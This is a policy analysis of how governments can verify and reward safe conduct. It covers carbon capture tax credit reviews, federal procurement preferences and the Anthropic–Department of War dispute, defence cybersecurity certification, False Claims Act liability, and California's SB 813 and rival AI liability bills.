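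A company whose analysis fails must submit a new one and go to the back of the queue. During a review it can supply missing information and correct minor errors, but it can't make larger changes. The Department of Energy's reviewers may not look at a draft beforehand or hint at whether it will succeed. This rule protects their independence, since reviewers who helped write an analysis would later be judging their own work. GAO recommends giving companies a limited chance to correct an analysis before it is rejected. The Department of Energy and the IRS both disagreed, and the IRS argued that companies can already submit supplementary information.

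Besides costing a company interest, delay can prevent it from selling its credit. Many companies receive approval too late to claim the credit on their original tax return, so they have to amend the return. The law doesn't allow a company to sell a credit that first appears on an amended return. A start-up that owes no tax could therefore complete the work and win approval but still be unable to sell its credit. Outside stakeholders told GAO that the delays also make it harder to find investors for new plants, but GAO interviewed only 26 of them, and some, such as carbon capture developers, would profit from easier approval.

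After the first approval, a company can skip approval for the next two years if its first analysis covers at least six months of data and its displacement factor doesn't fall by more than 0.05. With less data, it can skip one year. In GAO's example, a fall of 0.05 would change the annual credit by about $53,000, so the IRS accepts a modest error in return for fewer reviews.

Two other energy credits, for clean hydrogen and clean fuels, avoid individual review for common production methods. The Department of Energy has built models that calculate emissions for these methods, and companies submit the results with their tax returns. GAO recommended that the IRS study whether a similar model would work for common carbon products. The IRS objected that it lacked the legal authority and that a model would cost too much given how few companies claim this part of the credit. The two agencies disagreed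 with five of GAO's six recommendations and partly accepted the other, which was to develop more standard comparison products. *Carbon capture tax credit claims face long delays and rejections* (Accounting Today, 2026) quotes a written response from the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, who pointed out that Congress had revised the law repeatedly and that the agency had sought taxpayers' comments each time.

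### Selling the credit and recovering the money

Since 2022, a company that owes no tax has been able to sell the credit to another taxpayer or take it as a cash payment from the IRS for up to five years. In the IRS's view, the cash option makes 45Q work much like a refundable credit, and GAO has found that refundable credits carry a higher risk of improper payment than ordinary ones.

A company can sell a credit for its expected value before filing the tax return that claims it. If an audit later finds that the company stored less carbon than it claimed, the buyer has already used the credit to reduce its own tax, while the seller has the cash and the records from the storage site. IRS officials told GAO that this arrangement makes the credit harder to claw back.

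In December 2023, the IRS therefore began to require companies to register before they sell a credit or take it as cash. Officials review a company's basic eligibility and, if it stores carbon underground, ask for its approved monitoring plan. They told GAO that these reviews took significant resources in a very short time, and that they had discovered and prevented fraud early in some transferable credits.

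Registration can confirm that a plan exists but not how many tonnes a company will store, so the IRS still needs audits. From 2008 to January 2026, audits that involved the credit covered 18 taxpayers and 53 tax returns. These low totals are less worrying because fewer than 20 ordinary corporations claimed the credit each year before 2023. However, the number of corporate claims more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, and audits are slow. Companies generally filed their 2023 returns in 2024, the IRS began selecting them for audit in 2025, and few of those audits had finished by April 2026.

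The IRS, the EPA and the Department of Energy have lost many staff. Some of the IRS's specialists in the credit have left, and the loss of managers has delayed the selection of returns for audit. The IRS says these losses have not materially affected its ability to audit high-risk claims.

Enforcing the wage and apprenticeship conditions also depends on audits. A company that meets these conditions for its construction workers receives $85 a tonne instead of $17. IRS officials told GAO that only an audit can establish whether a company broke them. They expected the issue to arise first in returns for 2024, which they had not yet begun to examine.

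### The end of the EPA's reporting programme

The IRS's improved checks on buried carbon depend on EPA records. In September 2025, the EPA proposed to stop collecting greenhouse gas reports from 46 categories of facility, as its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) explains. For sites that store carbon underground, the proposal would end both the duty to have a monitoring plan and the annual reports of tonnes stored, but the tax credit that relies on them would remain.

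Industry groups wrote to the Treasury about the problem on 10 December 2025. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a watchdog group, points out that the Treasury and the IRS issued Notice 2026-1 nine days later. The notice created a safe harbor, a substitute method that the IRS promises to accept. If the EPA did not open its reporting system for 2025 by 10 June 2026, a company could give the same annual report to an independent engineer or geologist. The engineer or geologist would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the report was accurate and complete and that the storage complied with the EPA's rules as they stood at the end of 2025.

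The threat of a perjury charge gives the engineer a personal reason to be careful. But the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Treasury Establishes 45Q Carbon Capture Tax Credit Safe Harbor* that the notice doesn't define independence, so it is unclear, for example, whether an engineer who earns much of their income from the company would qualify. The same conflict of interest arises with other privately paid verifiers. The company also keeps the certificate in its own records instead of filing it with its tax return, so the IRS will see it only on request.

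In August 2026, a second notice extended the arrangement beyond 2025 and widened it to cover oil recovery. According to White & Case's *IRS expands and extends safe harbor for reporting storage of carbon oxide* (2026), the arrangement now applies to any year for which the EPA has not opened its system by 31 March of the following year, until new Treasury guidance replaces it. It also covers reports of leaks. Because a leak can require a company to repay the credit, repayment may depend on the same privately held certificates.

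The EPA has not made a final decision. In February it moved the deadline for 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October 2026, and in April environmental groups challenged the delay in court (Bloomberg Government, *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay*, 2026). In October the agency postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, while it considers comments on the proposal, according to a notice on its reporting website (EPA, 2026). The Treasury asked for suggestions, due by 30 October, on what should replace the EPA's standard.

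New projects face another problem because the second notice still requires oil producers who use the safe harbor to have an EPA-approved plan. Steptoe's *Treasury expands and extends section 45Q Subpart RR safe harbor* notes that the notice creates no other way to get one. IRS officials told GAO that the EPA had approved no new plans since the end of October 2025. The EPA attributed the pause to a staff reorganisation and said reviews had resumed.

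Without the EPA's programme, the IRS would lose a separate set of figures that it could compare with every return. That comparison matters because the agency doesn't measure the carbon itself. At $85 a tonne, a company that overstated its storage by 100,000 tonnes would gain $8.5 million. IEEFA's *Planned Treasury rule change could hide billions in CO2 tax credit claims* (2026), a critique from an energy research institute, goes too far in arguing that even the IRS can't verify claims without the programme. Auditors could still demand the certificate and the measurements behind it, although all of this evidence would come from the company or someone it hired.

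If the EPA's reports disappear, outsiders such as senators and journalists will also have little to compare with the total value of the claims, because tax returns are confidential. In 2019, Menendez could ask about the mismatch because the EPA had published how much carbon companies reported storing.

### Whether to pay first or check first

Checking claims before paying them makes honest companies wait, while paying first means the government has to recover money from companies that made mistakes or cheated. The better choice depends on how long the check takes, how many claims are invalid and how much money the government can get back.

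An example with illustrative numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a check takes two years and companies discount future money at 10% a year, so the wait cuts a credit's value by 17%. If one claim in ten is invalid, checking first costs honest companies about 16 cents for every dollar claimed, valid or not. Paying first and later recovering 60% of the invalid claims costs the government 4 cents. But if half the claims are invalid and the government can recover only a fifth of the money, perhaps because companies have sold their credits, paying first costs the government 40 cents, while checking first costs honest companies about 9 cents. Paying first would probably also attract more invalid claims, which strengthens the case for checking first when recovery is difficult.

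When a check takes minutes, the government should make it before paying, even if few claims are invalid. The IRS could have checked monitoring plans this way by asking for them from the start. Lifecycle analyses take longer to review properly. For these, the government could pay promptly when a company uses a standard method and require advance approval only for unusual ones, as it does with hydrogen and clean fuels. It could also pay part of a credit at once and hold back the rest until the review ends, which would limit both the company's wait and the amount the government might have to recover.

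A company paid only on proof must first finance the work itself, even if payment is prompt. Grants avoid this by paying in advance, but the public then bears the loss if a project fails. The Department of Energy invested $1.1 billion in nine large carbon capture demonstrations between 2010 and 2017, with mixed results. GAO found that the projects at coal plants generally did worse than those at other industrial sites, mainly because outside factors made the coal projects uneconomic. A credit paid by the tonne would have cost the public nothing for plants that never captured carbon, but some plants might never have raised the money to start.

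An AI safety credit could include both kinds of check. An official can confirm in minutes that a developer has published a safety framework. Deciding whether a project counts as safety research is closer to reviewing a lifecycle analysis, but with no established product to compare the project with.

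## Preference in government purchasing

A government can also reward safe AI developers by buying from them. US agencies already favour some bidders for reasons other than price and quality. When a small firm from a designated poor area competes with larger companies for a federal contract, the agency can add 10% to the larger companies' prices before comparing bids. If the same rule applied to AI safety, a developer with the required evidence could bid $103 million and beat a rival's bid of $100 million, which the agency would treat as $110 million. The public would pay an extra $3 million for whatever safety the evidence represented.

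A preference gives an advantage to suppliers that have evidence of safe development, while a condition of sale excludes every supplier that lacks it, however cheap or capable its product. Conditions put more pressure than preferences on companies that need government work, but a company gains nothing by exceeding them, and they no longer favour anyone once every serious bidder complies. A preference can keep rewarding the safest supplier, though an agency may let price or performance outweigh it. Companies that don't want government contracts can ignore both.

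### What federal buyers ask of AI companies

In late 2026, federal purchasing rules for AI consist mostly of conditions, few of which concern safety. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, issued an AI contract clause on 1 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause is a deviation from the GSA's regulations, which allows immediate use before formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) says the clause would take effect on 19 October.

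The drafts show that the GSA initially focused more on removing suppliers' limits on how their AI is used than on rewarding them. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* reports that the March version would have made contractors license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden their own safety policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the GSA pulled back from that licence in June. The GSA also replaced a proposed ban on foreign AI components with a preference based on nationality rather than safety, favouring language models from companies incorporated in the United States.

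Another condition concerns political neutrality. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and that the Pentagon gave its own buyers guidance on these principles in October 2026. Truth-seeking overlaps with safety because, under the order, models should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. But a model that meets these requirements could still help someone build a weapon.

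An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget comes closer to a safety rule. It told agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in decisions about benefits or medical care, before using it. The duty falls mainly on the agencies, and a model that passes easily gains no advantage over one that barely passes.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) traces it to Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the procedure. Several departments develop classified benchmarks of a model's cyber capabilities. A developer may submit a model, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it crosses the threshold.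 If it does, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

This procedure gives participating developers no advantage in bidding for contracts. The benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how well its developer controls it, and a high score leads to delay. A developer might gain goodwill, but according to the proposal, this is probably not worth the time, because companies can't see the classified benchmarks or check that the NSA applies them consistently. Early access is a real benefit, but it goes to the trusted partners, and the order sets no criteria for choosing them.

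Three weeks before the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House for a stricter rule in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). A frontier developer would need to complete a government-designed evaluation and receive approval for release before it could win federal contracts. The letter suggests covering developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Reviewers would test whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and perhaps also test for deception and self-replication. This condition of sale would penalise a developer whose model failed, but would not favour the safest of those that passed.

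Only Arbel's AI Safety Charter would give safer suppliers a preference, and no agency has adopted it. Arbel would admit firms "demonstrating safety leadership" but doesn't say how to test for that. An agency would have to choose a proxy, and might have to defend it, because losing bidders can challenge federal contract awards. These challenges could make the preference easier to enforce, since rivals have a reason to expose false safety claims and may know enough to recognise them. They would also make an undefined standard like "leadership" hard to use.

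### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A purchasing preference for safety works only if the buyer wants safety, and agencies have other aims. In 2026, the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two restrictions on the use of its model, Claude.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the background, which is mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing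 them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

That autumn, the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

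Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It said it was not second-guessing military operations and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with lawful operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)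 reports that the government's lawyer warned in court of "new red lines". Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Two courts have reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin set aside one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but noted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

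On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read the broader 2018 law to cover any supplier that could manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic has no remote "kill switch", but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department needs new versions. The majority also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor openly enforcing restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

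On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, Anthropic remains excluded from the department's own systems, but Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

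Whoever wins, the dispute shows how much a preference for safe AI depends on the buyer. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but the department treated as a defect the limits that Anthropic had adopted partly for safety. The department's supporters can reply that software that might fail in battle is itself unsafe. A preference would not settle this kind of disagreement, because the agency writing the contract decides what counts as safe.

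Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its agreement with the department. A modest preference for safety would be a weak incentive compared with a possible loss of that size. However, the dispute concerned restrictions on the customer, so an agency might still welcome suppliers that test their models more thoroughly or guard them better against theft.

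### How defence contractors came to need outside inspection

The Department of Defense wants its contractors to protect its data and has spent years trying to verify that they do. Contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information, including technical details of weapons. In 2018, The Washington Post reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had taken 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor.

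By the end of 2017, contractors holding such information had to meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements, such as multifactor login and limits on who can open which files. At first the department relied on **self-attestation**, a firm's signed statement that it meets a requirement, accepted without a prior outside check. A firm accepted the standard by signing the contract, and it could leave some requirements unfinished if it had a written plan for completing them.

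The department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the contractors it examined had not consistently put the required protections in place. Some lacked multifactor login or strong passwords, and some had not fixed known weaknesses. These were basic measures that an inspector could confirm quickly.

From late 2020, contractors had to give the department a score from −203 to a perfect 110, which most of them still calculated themselves. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena.

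The department responded by developing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre. Firms with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Most firms with more sensitive information need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years. The assessor reads documents, interviews staff and tests systems against 320 objectives. A senior official at the firm must also affirm each year that it still complies. CMMC is a condition of sale, so a firm with excellent security gets no advantage over one that just passes.

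In its 2024 rule, the department estimated what the checks would cost a firm over three years:

| | Self-assessment | Outside certification |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm | about $37,000 | about $105,000 |
| Larger firm | about $49,000 | about $118,000 |

Outside checking therefore costs a small firm about $22,500 more a year. The estimates leave out the cost of the security itself, on the grounds that contractors already had to provide it. The department expected about 77,000 firms to need an outside certificate, so the extra verification would cost around $1.7 billion a year in total. A small machine shop with one defence contract might reasonably give up the work rather than pay an extra $22,500 a year, but a bill of that size would be trivial for a frontier AI developer.

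An AI safety assessment would cost far more than a CMMC assessment, because AI safety has no equivalent of CMMC's 320 objectives, which an assessor can confirm one by one. The proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists calls for federally funded research centres to test frontier models under the June executive order. It suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that to test the models of a handful of developers, mainly for cyber capabilities. Unlike CMMC's private assessors, these centres would not depend on the companies they assess, because the government would fund them.

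CMMC has also been slow. The department published the first version in January 2020, and under its final schedule, outside certificates become a general requirement in the phase that starts on 10 November 2026. The underlying security standard changed little in that time, but tests for frontier AI models would go out of date much sooner.

### Spot checks on greener electronics

EPEAT, a register that helps buyers choose computers and other electronics that meet environmental criteria, uses lighter checks. The Global Electronics Council, a non-profit, runs it. In 2007, an executive order required US agencies to choose registered products for at least 95% of their electronics purchases where a standard existed. Under the register's original design, a product that meets all the required criteria earns Bronze, one that also meets half of the optional criteria earns Silver, and one that meets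 three-quarters earns Gold. A buyer can therefore require Bronze and give extra points for Gold.

A manufacturer declares which criteria its product meets, and an approved body reviews its evidence. After products are listed, investigators select some for spot checks. They may ask for documents, or obtain a product to take apart or send to a laboratory. If a claim fails, the manufacturer must correct it or lose the listing, and the programme publishes the results. Checking a sample keeps the cost low and lets products reach the market quickly, but buyers may rely on a false claim for some time before anyone tests it.

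Such a preference can influence a large company, but vague criteria can weaken it, as Apple's case showed in 2012. In July, Apple withdrew 39 products from the EPEAT register, shortly after launching a laptop with a glued-in battery that repair specialists criticised. San Francisco officials said the city would stop buying Apple computers, and within days Apple called the withdrawal a mistake and returned to the register. EPEAT then investigated several thin laptops, including Apple's. Its criteria called for products that people could upgrade and take apart with commonly available tools. EPEAT passed all the laptops after deciding that an external port could be enough to make a laptop upgradeable and that a tool was commonly available if anyone could buy it.

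### What false claims liability adds

If a manufacturer lies to a register like EPEAT, the register can remove the product. A private customer who paid slightly more for it would rarely find it worthwhile to sue. A company that lies to win a federal contract faces the False Claims Act. Under the Act, the government can recover three times its loss, plus a fine for each claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by not checking whether its claims are true.

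The Act also rewards insiders who speak up. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, received $2.61 million after accusing the company of misrepresenting its security. Similarly, an AI researcher may know long before an outside auditor could that a promised safety test never happened.

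The Justice Department has announced several settlements over defence contractors' cybersecurity:

| Contractor | Date | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million |
| Pennsylvania State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million |
| Raytheon, its parent RTX and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 |

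These amounts exceed the cost of a CMMC certificate, but they are small for the largest contractors. RTX's annual sales are around $80 billion.

How much the Act deters false safety claims depends on how a court measures the government's loss. Suppose a developer earns a $10 million profit on a $100 million contract that it won with a false safety claim. If the court treats the whole price as the loss, the developer owes $300 million, and a detection chance of just over 3% makes the lie unprofitable on average. If the software worked and the court puts the loss at $5 million, the developer owes $15 million, and the chance must exceed 67% for the lie to be unprofitable. A contract could reduce this uncertainty by stating how much of the price pays for the safety work.

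The statement must also be specific enough to disprove. A whistleblower could disprove "We ran these tests on this model before release and have attached all the results," but not "We are a leader in safety." The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a company can't escape liability by later finding a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule if it believed its claim was false when it made it. But proving what a company believed is difficult, especially when experts disagree about what adequate testing involves.

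Having few suppliers also weakens the threat of barring a dishonest contractor from future work. The government may hesitate to do so if only three or four companies sell what it needs. The department found Anthropic hard to give up even during their dispute. The day after it finalised the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

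Finally, the broken promise must have mattered to the buyer. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government keeps paying a contractor that it knows has broken a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material to its decision to pay. Aerojet argued that agencies knew about its security gaps and gave it contracts anyway. The Justice Department can also take over a whistleblower's case and ask the court to dismiss it. If an agency includes a safety promise in a contract but never asks about it, the promise could therefore become almost unenforceable.

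## Protection from lawsuits: California's SB 813 and rival bills

A government that buys AI can sue a supplier that lied to win the contract. Most people injured by an AI system have no contract with its developer, so they usually have to prove negligence. A liability safe harbor attracts developers only if they fear being sued. It protects the public only if meeting its conditions is good evidence that a developer was careful.

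California legislators spent about a year and a half on the idea. Their bill, SB 813, at first offered certified developers near immunity from lawsuits, but the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 offers almost no protection.

### What four grades of protection do to a lawsuit

In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill. To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused real harm. They must show that each point is more likely true than not.

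Suppose Ana asks a household chatbot how to clear a drain. It tells her to mix two products that release chlorine gas when combined, and the damage to her lungs costs her $400,000 in medical bills and lost pay. She sues the developer. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, her lawyer finds that engineers had reported this fault two months earlier and that a manager had postponed the fix to meet a launch date. A state-approved private body had certified the chatbot, but its tests did not cover household chemicals.

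Ana has a strong case if there is no safe harbor. If certified products have full immunity, the court dismisses her case at the start, probably before anyone outside the company learns of the manager's decision.

An **affirmative defence** defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The developer has to prove the defence, but here it only has to show that the chatbot had a valid certificate on the day Ana was injured. If it does, she loses unless an exception applies. An exception for intentional misconduct probably wouldn't help her, because the manager was careless but did not mean to hurt anyone.

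With a **rebuttable presumption** of reasonable care, the court assumes that the developer was careful until Ana proves otherwise. The engineers' report and the manager's decision are probably enough to prove that it wasn't. The presumption's effect depends on how much evidence is needed to overcome it. Ana already had to prove carelessness under the ordinary rule, so a presumption that any good contrary evidence can overcome changes little. The presumption would hurt her more if her only evidence were the chatbot's bad answer.

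If the certificate is merely relevant evidence, the jury hears about both the certificate and the postponed fix and decides how much weight to give each. The developer can argue that it paid for an outside check, and Ana can reply that the check missed a fault the manager knew about.

Ana might also sue over a defective product, and she could win that claim without proving that the developer was careless. A presumption of reasonable care would then do little to help the developer, but an affirmative defence to any injury claim would still defeat her claim. Courts are still working out when software counts as a product.

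### How SB 813 lost its protection

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. A month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan from Fathom, an AI safety non-profit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and votes, shows how the proposed protection from lawsuits then shrank.

| Version | Who would assess AI | Effect on a lawsuit |
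|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers that the attorney general approves | Affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Private organisations that a new state commission approves | None |
| June 2026 | Auditors applying two tiers of state standards | None |
| July 2026 | The same | An audit is relevant evidence |
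| September 2026 (law) | Private organisations that a state agency approves | An audit is relevant evidence |

The law firm Pillsbury called the March 2025 version a "certification shield" and told developers that a certificate could be a strategic asset. The Senate committee's staff were more critical, pointing out that the shield covered everyone who used a certified system, as well as its developer. In their example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer, and the state could only withdraw the certifier's approval.

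The process for choosing certifiers was also weak. The attorney general had to approve at least one certifier and could not change an applicant's plan. Certifiers would audit their own independence from the industry. Fathom told the committee that only a few organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a presumption that covered only developers. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The engineers' report in Ana's case would probably have been enough, so the reward was already much smaller.

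The Senate Appropriations Committee stopped the bill that May, after its staff warned of costs to the attorney general's office and the courts. In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined version would change the type of legal protection. McNerney's amendments in January 2026 removed the presumption, and the committee approved the new version 17 days later.

The most likely reason for dropping the protection is that it drew opposition without winning the industry's support. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account, and that injured people should not lose their rights if a certifier's standards were bad. Child-safety and technology-accountability groups objected that developers could recklessly cut corners. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association, also opposed the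 bill while it still offered near-immunity, complaining that its terms were vague and that the industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. After the protection was removed, TechNet objected that the bill lacked clear incentives.

The two tiers of standards introduced in June 2026 would have created a different incentive, because the higher tier, like the Gold rating for computers, could have helped a developer stand out to customers even without legal protection. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law already required, and an "advanced safety standard" would have identified systems that went substantially further.

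The commission would have needed experts to write these standards and keep them current for every kind of AI that state law covers. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff estimated an ongoing cost likely to reach tens of millions of dollars. By 24 August, the bill no longer included the tiers or the commission, probably because of that estimate.

### What the 2026 law does

The Assembly passed the final bill 67 to 6, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. Newsom signed it on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework.

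Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate private bodies called **independent verification organizations (IVOs)**. An IVO is an AI auditor that has shown the agency its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish what applicants have to submit, how it will judge them and when it will suspend or remove them. Grounds for removal include false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

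The agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical staff and is free from the control of the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company a market rate but may not accept any payment that depends on the result. A disappointed developer can still hire a different IVO the next year, so an IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its funding, starting at least a year after its designation. If the agency takes until the deadline to publish its criteria, the first reports will not arrive before 2029. An IVO may withhold trade secrets and security details from these reports, but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

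No developer has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys had pointed out that courts could already consider such evidence, so this clause probably adds little.

It is also unclear which audits the clause covers, so a developer can't yet tell which audit would help it in court. The two-tier version would have had the state publish standards for AI systems. The final law mainly sets criteria for auditors, and its only reference to standards for AI is that the agency and its working groups should identify existing ones.

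The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent listed in the Senate's final analysis, warned that the undefined standards could make voluntary audits a de facto expectation. Ana's lawyer, for example, might ask why the developer had never hired an IVO. The law prevents a court from holding a company liable solely for failing to meet a standard, but it does not prevent the lawyer from asking that question. The clause might therefore encourage audits more by making unaudited developers look bad than by rewarding audited ones.

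Anthropic, Fathom and the advocacy group Encode supported the final bill. Anthropic argued that ordinary auditors check a company's internal controls, while IVOs can test the models themselves. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI would have preferred a federal requirement but called California's approach a step in the right direction. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, saw it as the start of a system in which more audits would eventually be required.

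Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version that also set minimum standards for any AI audit required by state law. State law required no AI audits when the Assembly committee reviewed SB 813 in July 2026, although several bills had proposed such a requirement. Opponents of AB 1405, including TechNet, had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent", and the two laws begin to build it.

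### What rival bills ask for

Other legislators have proposed giving developers more protection, in some cases while requiring much less evidence. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or engineer uses the developers' AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations, and the specifications that guide its behaviour. The professional would remain responsible for the client, which makes sense if an expert can learn from the documents when not to trust the model. Ana had no professional to protect her, so the bill would not affect her case.

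Illinois's SB 3444 would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as mass casualties, if they published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm recklessly or intentionally. A court would still examine the developer's conduct, but victims could no longer win by proving only ordinary carelessness. Ohio's HB 628 is closer to the original SB 813 because it relies on licensed independent verification organizations.

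A published report is easy to check but may reveal little about how careful the developer was. An IVO's assessment costs far more but could reveal much more. Requiring a published report would be reasonable for a small reward, but SB 3444 makes it a condition for protection from lawsuits over the largest harms.

Other bills require audits instead of rewarding developers who accept them with protection from lawsuits. Illinois's SB 315 covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had complied with the law. The auditor would see all the records it reasonably needed, and the developer would publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

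In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have required the largest developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. Obernolte's separate FRONTIER Act, dated 22 July, takes up that idea with two levels of checking. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

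A developer would need an annual compliance audit if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The audit would check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, a licensed IVO would also assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate.

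The IVO's task would be much harder than the auditor's. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so the IVO would have to estimate both. Two competent IVOs could disagree widely about the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon and about how much good the model will do.

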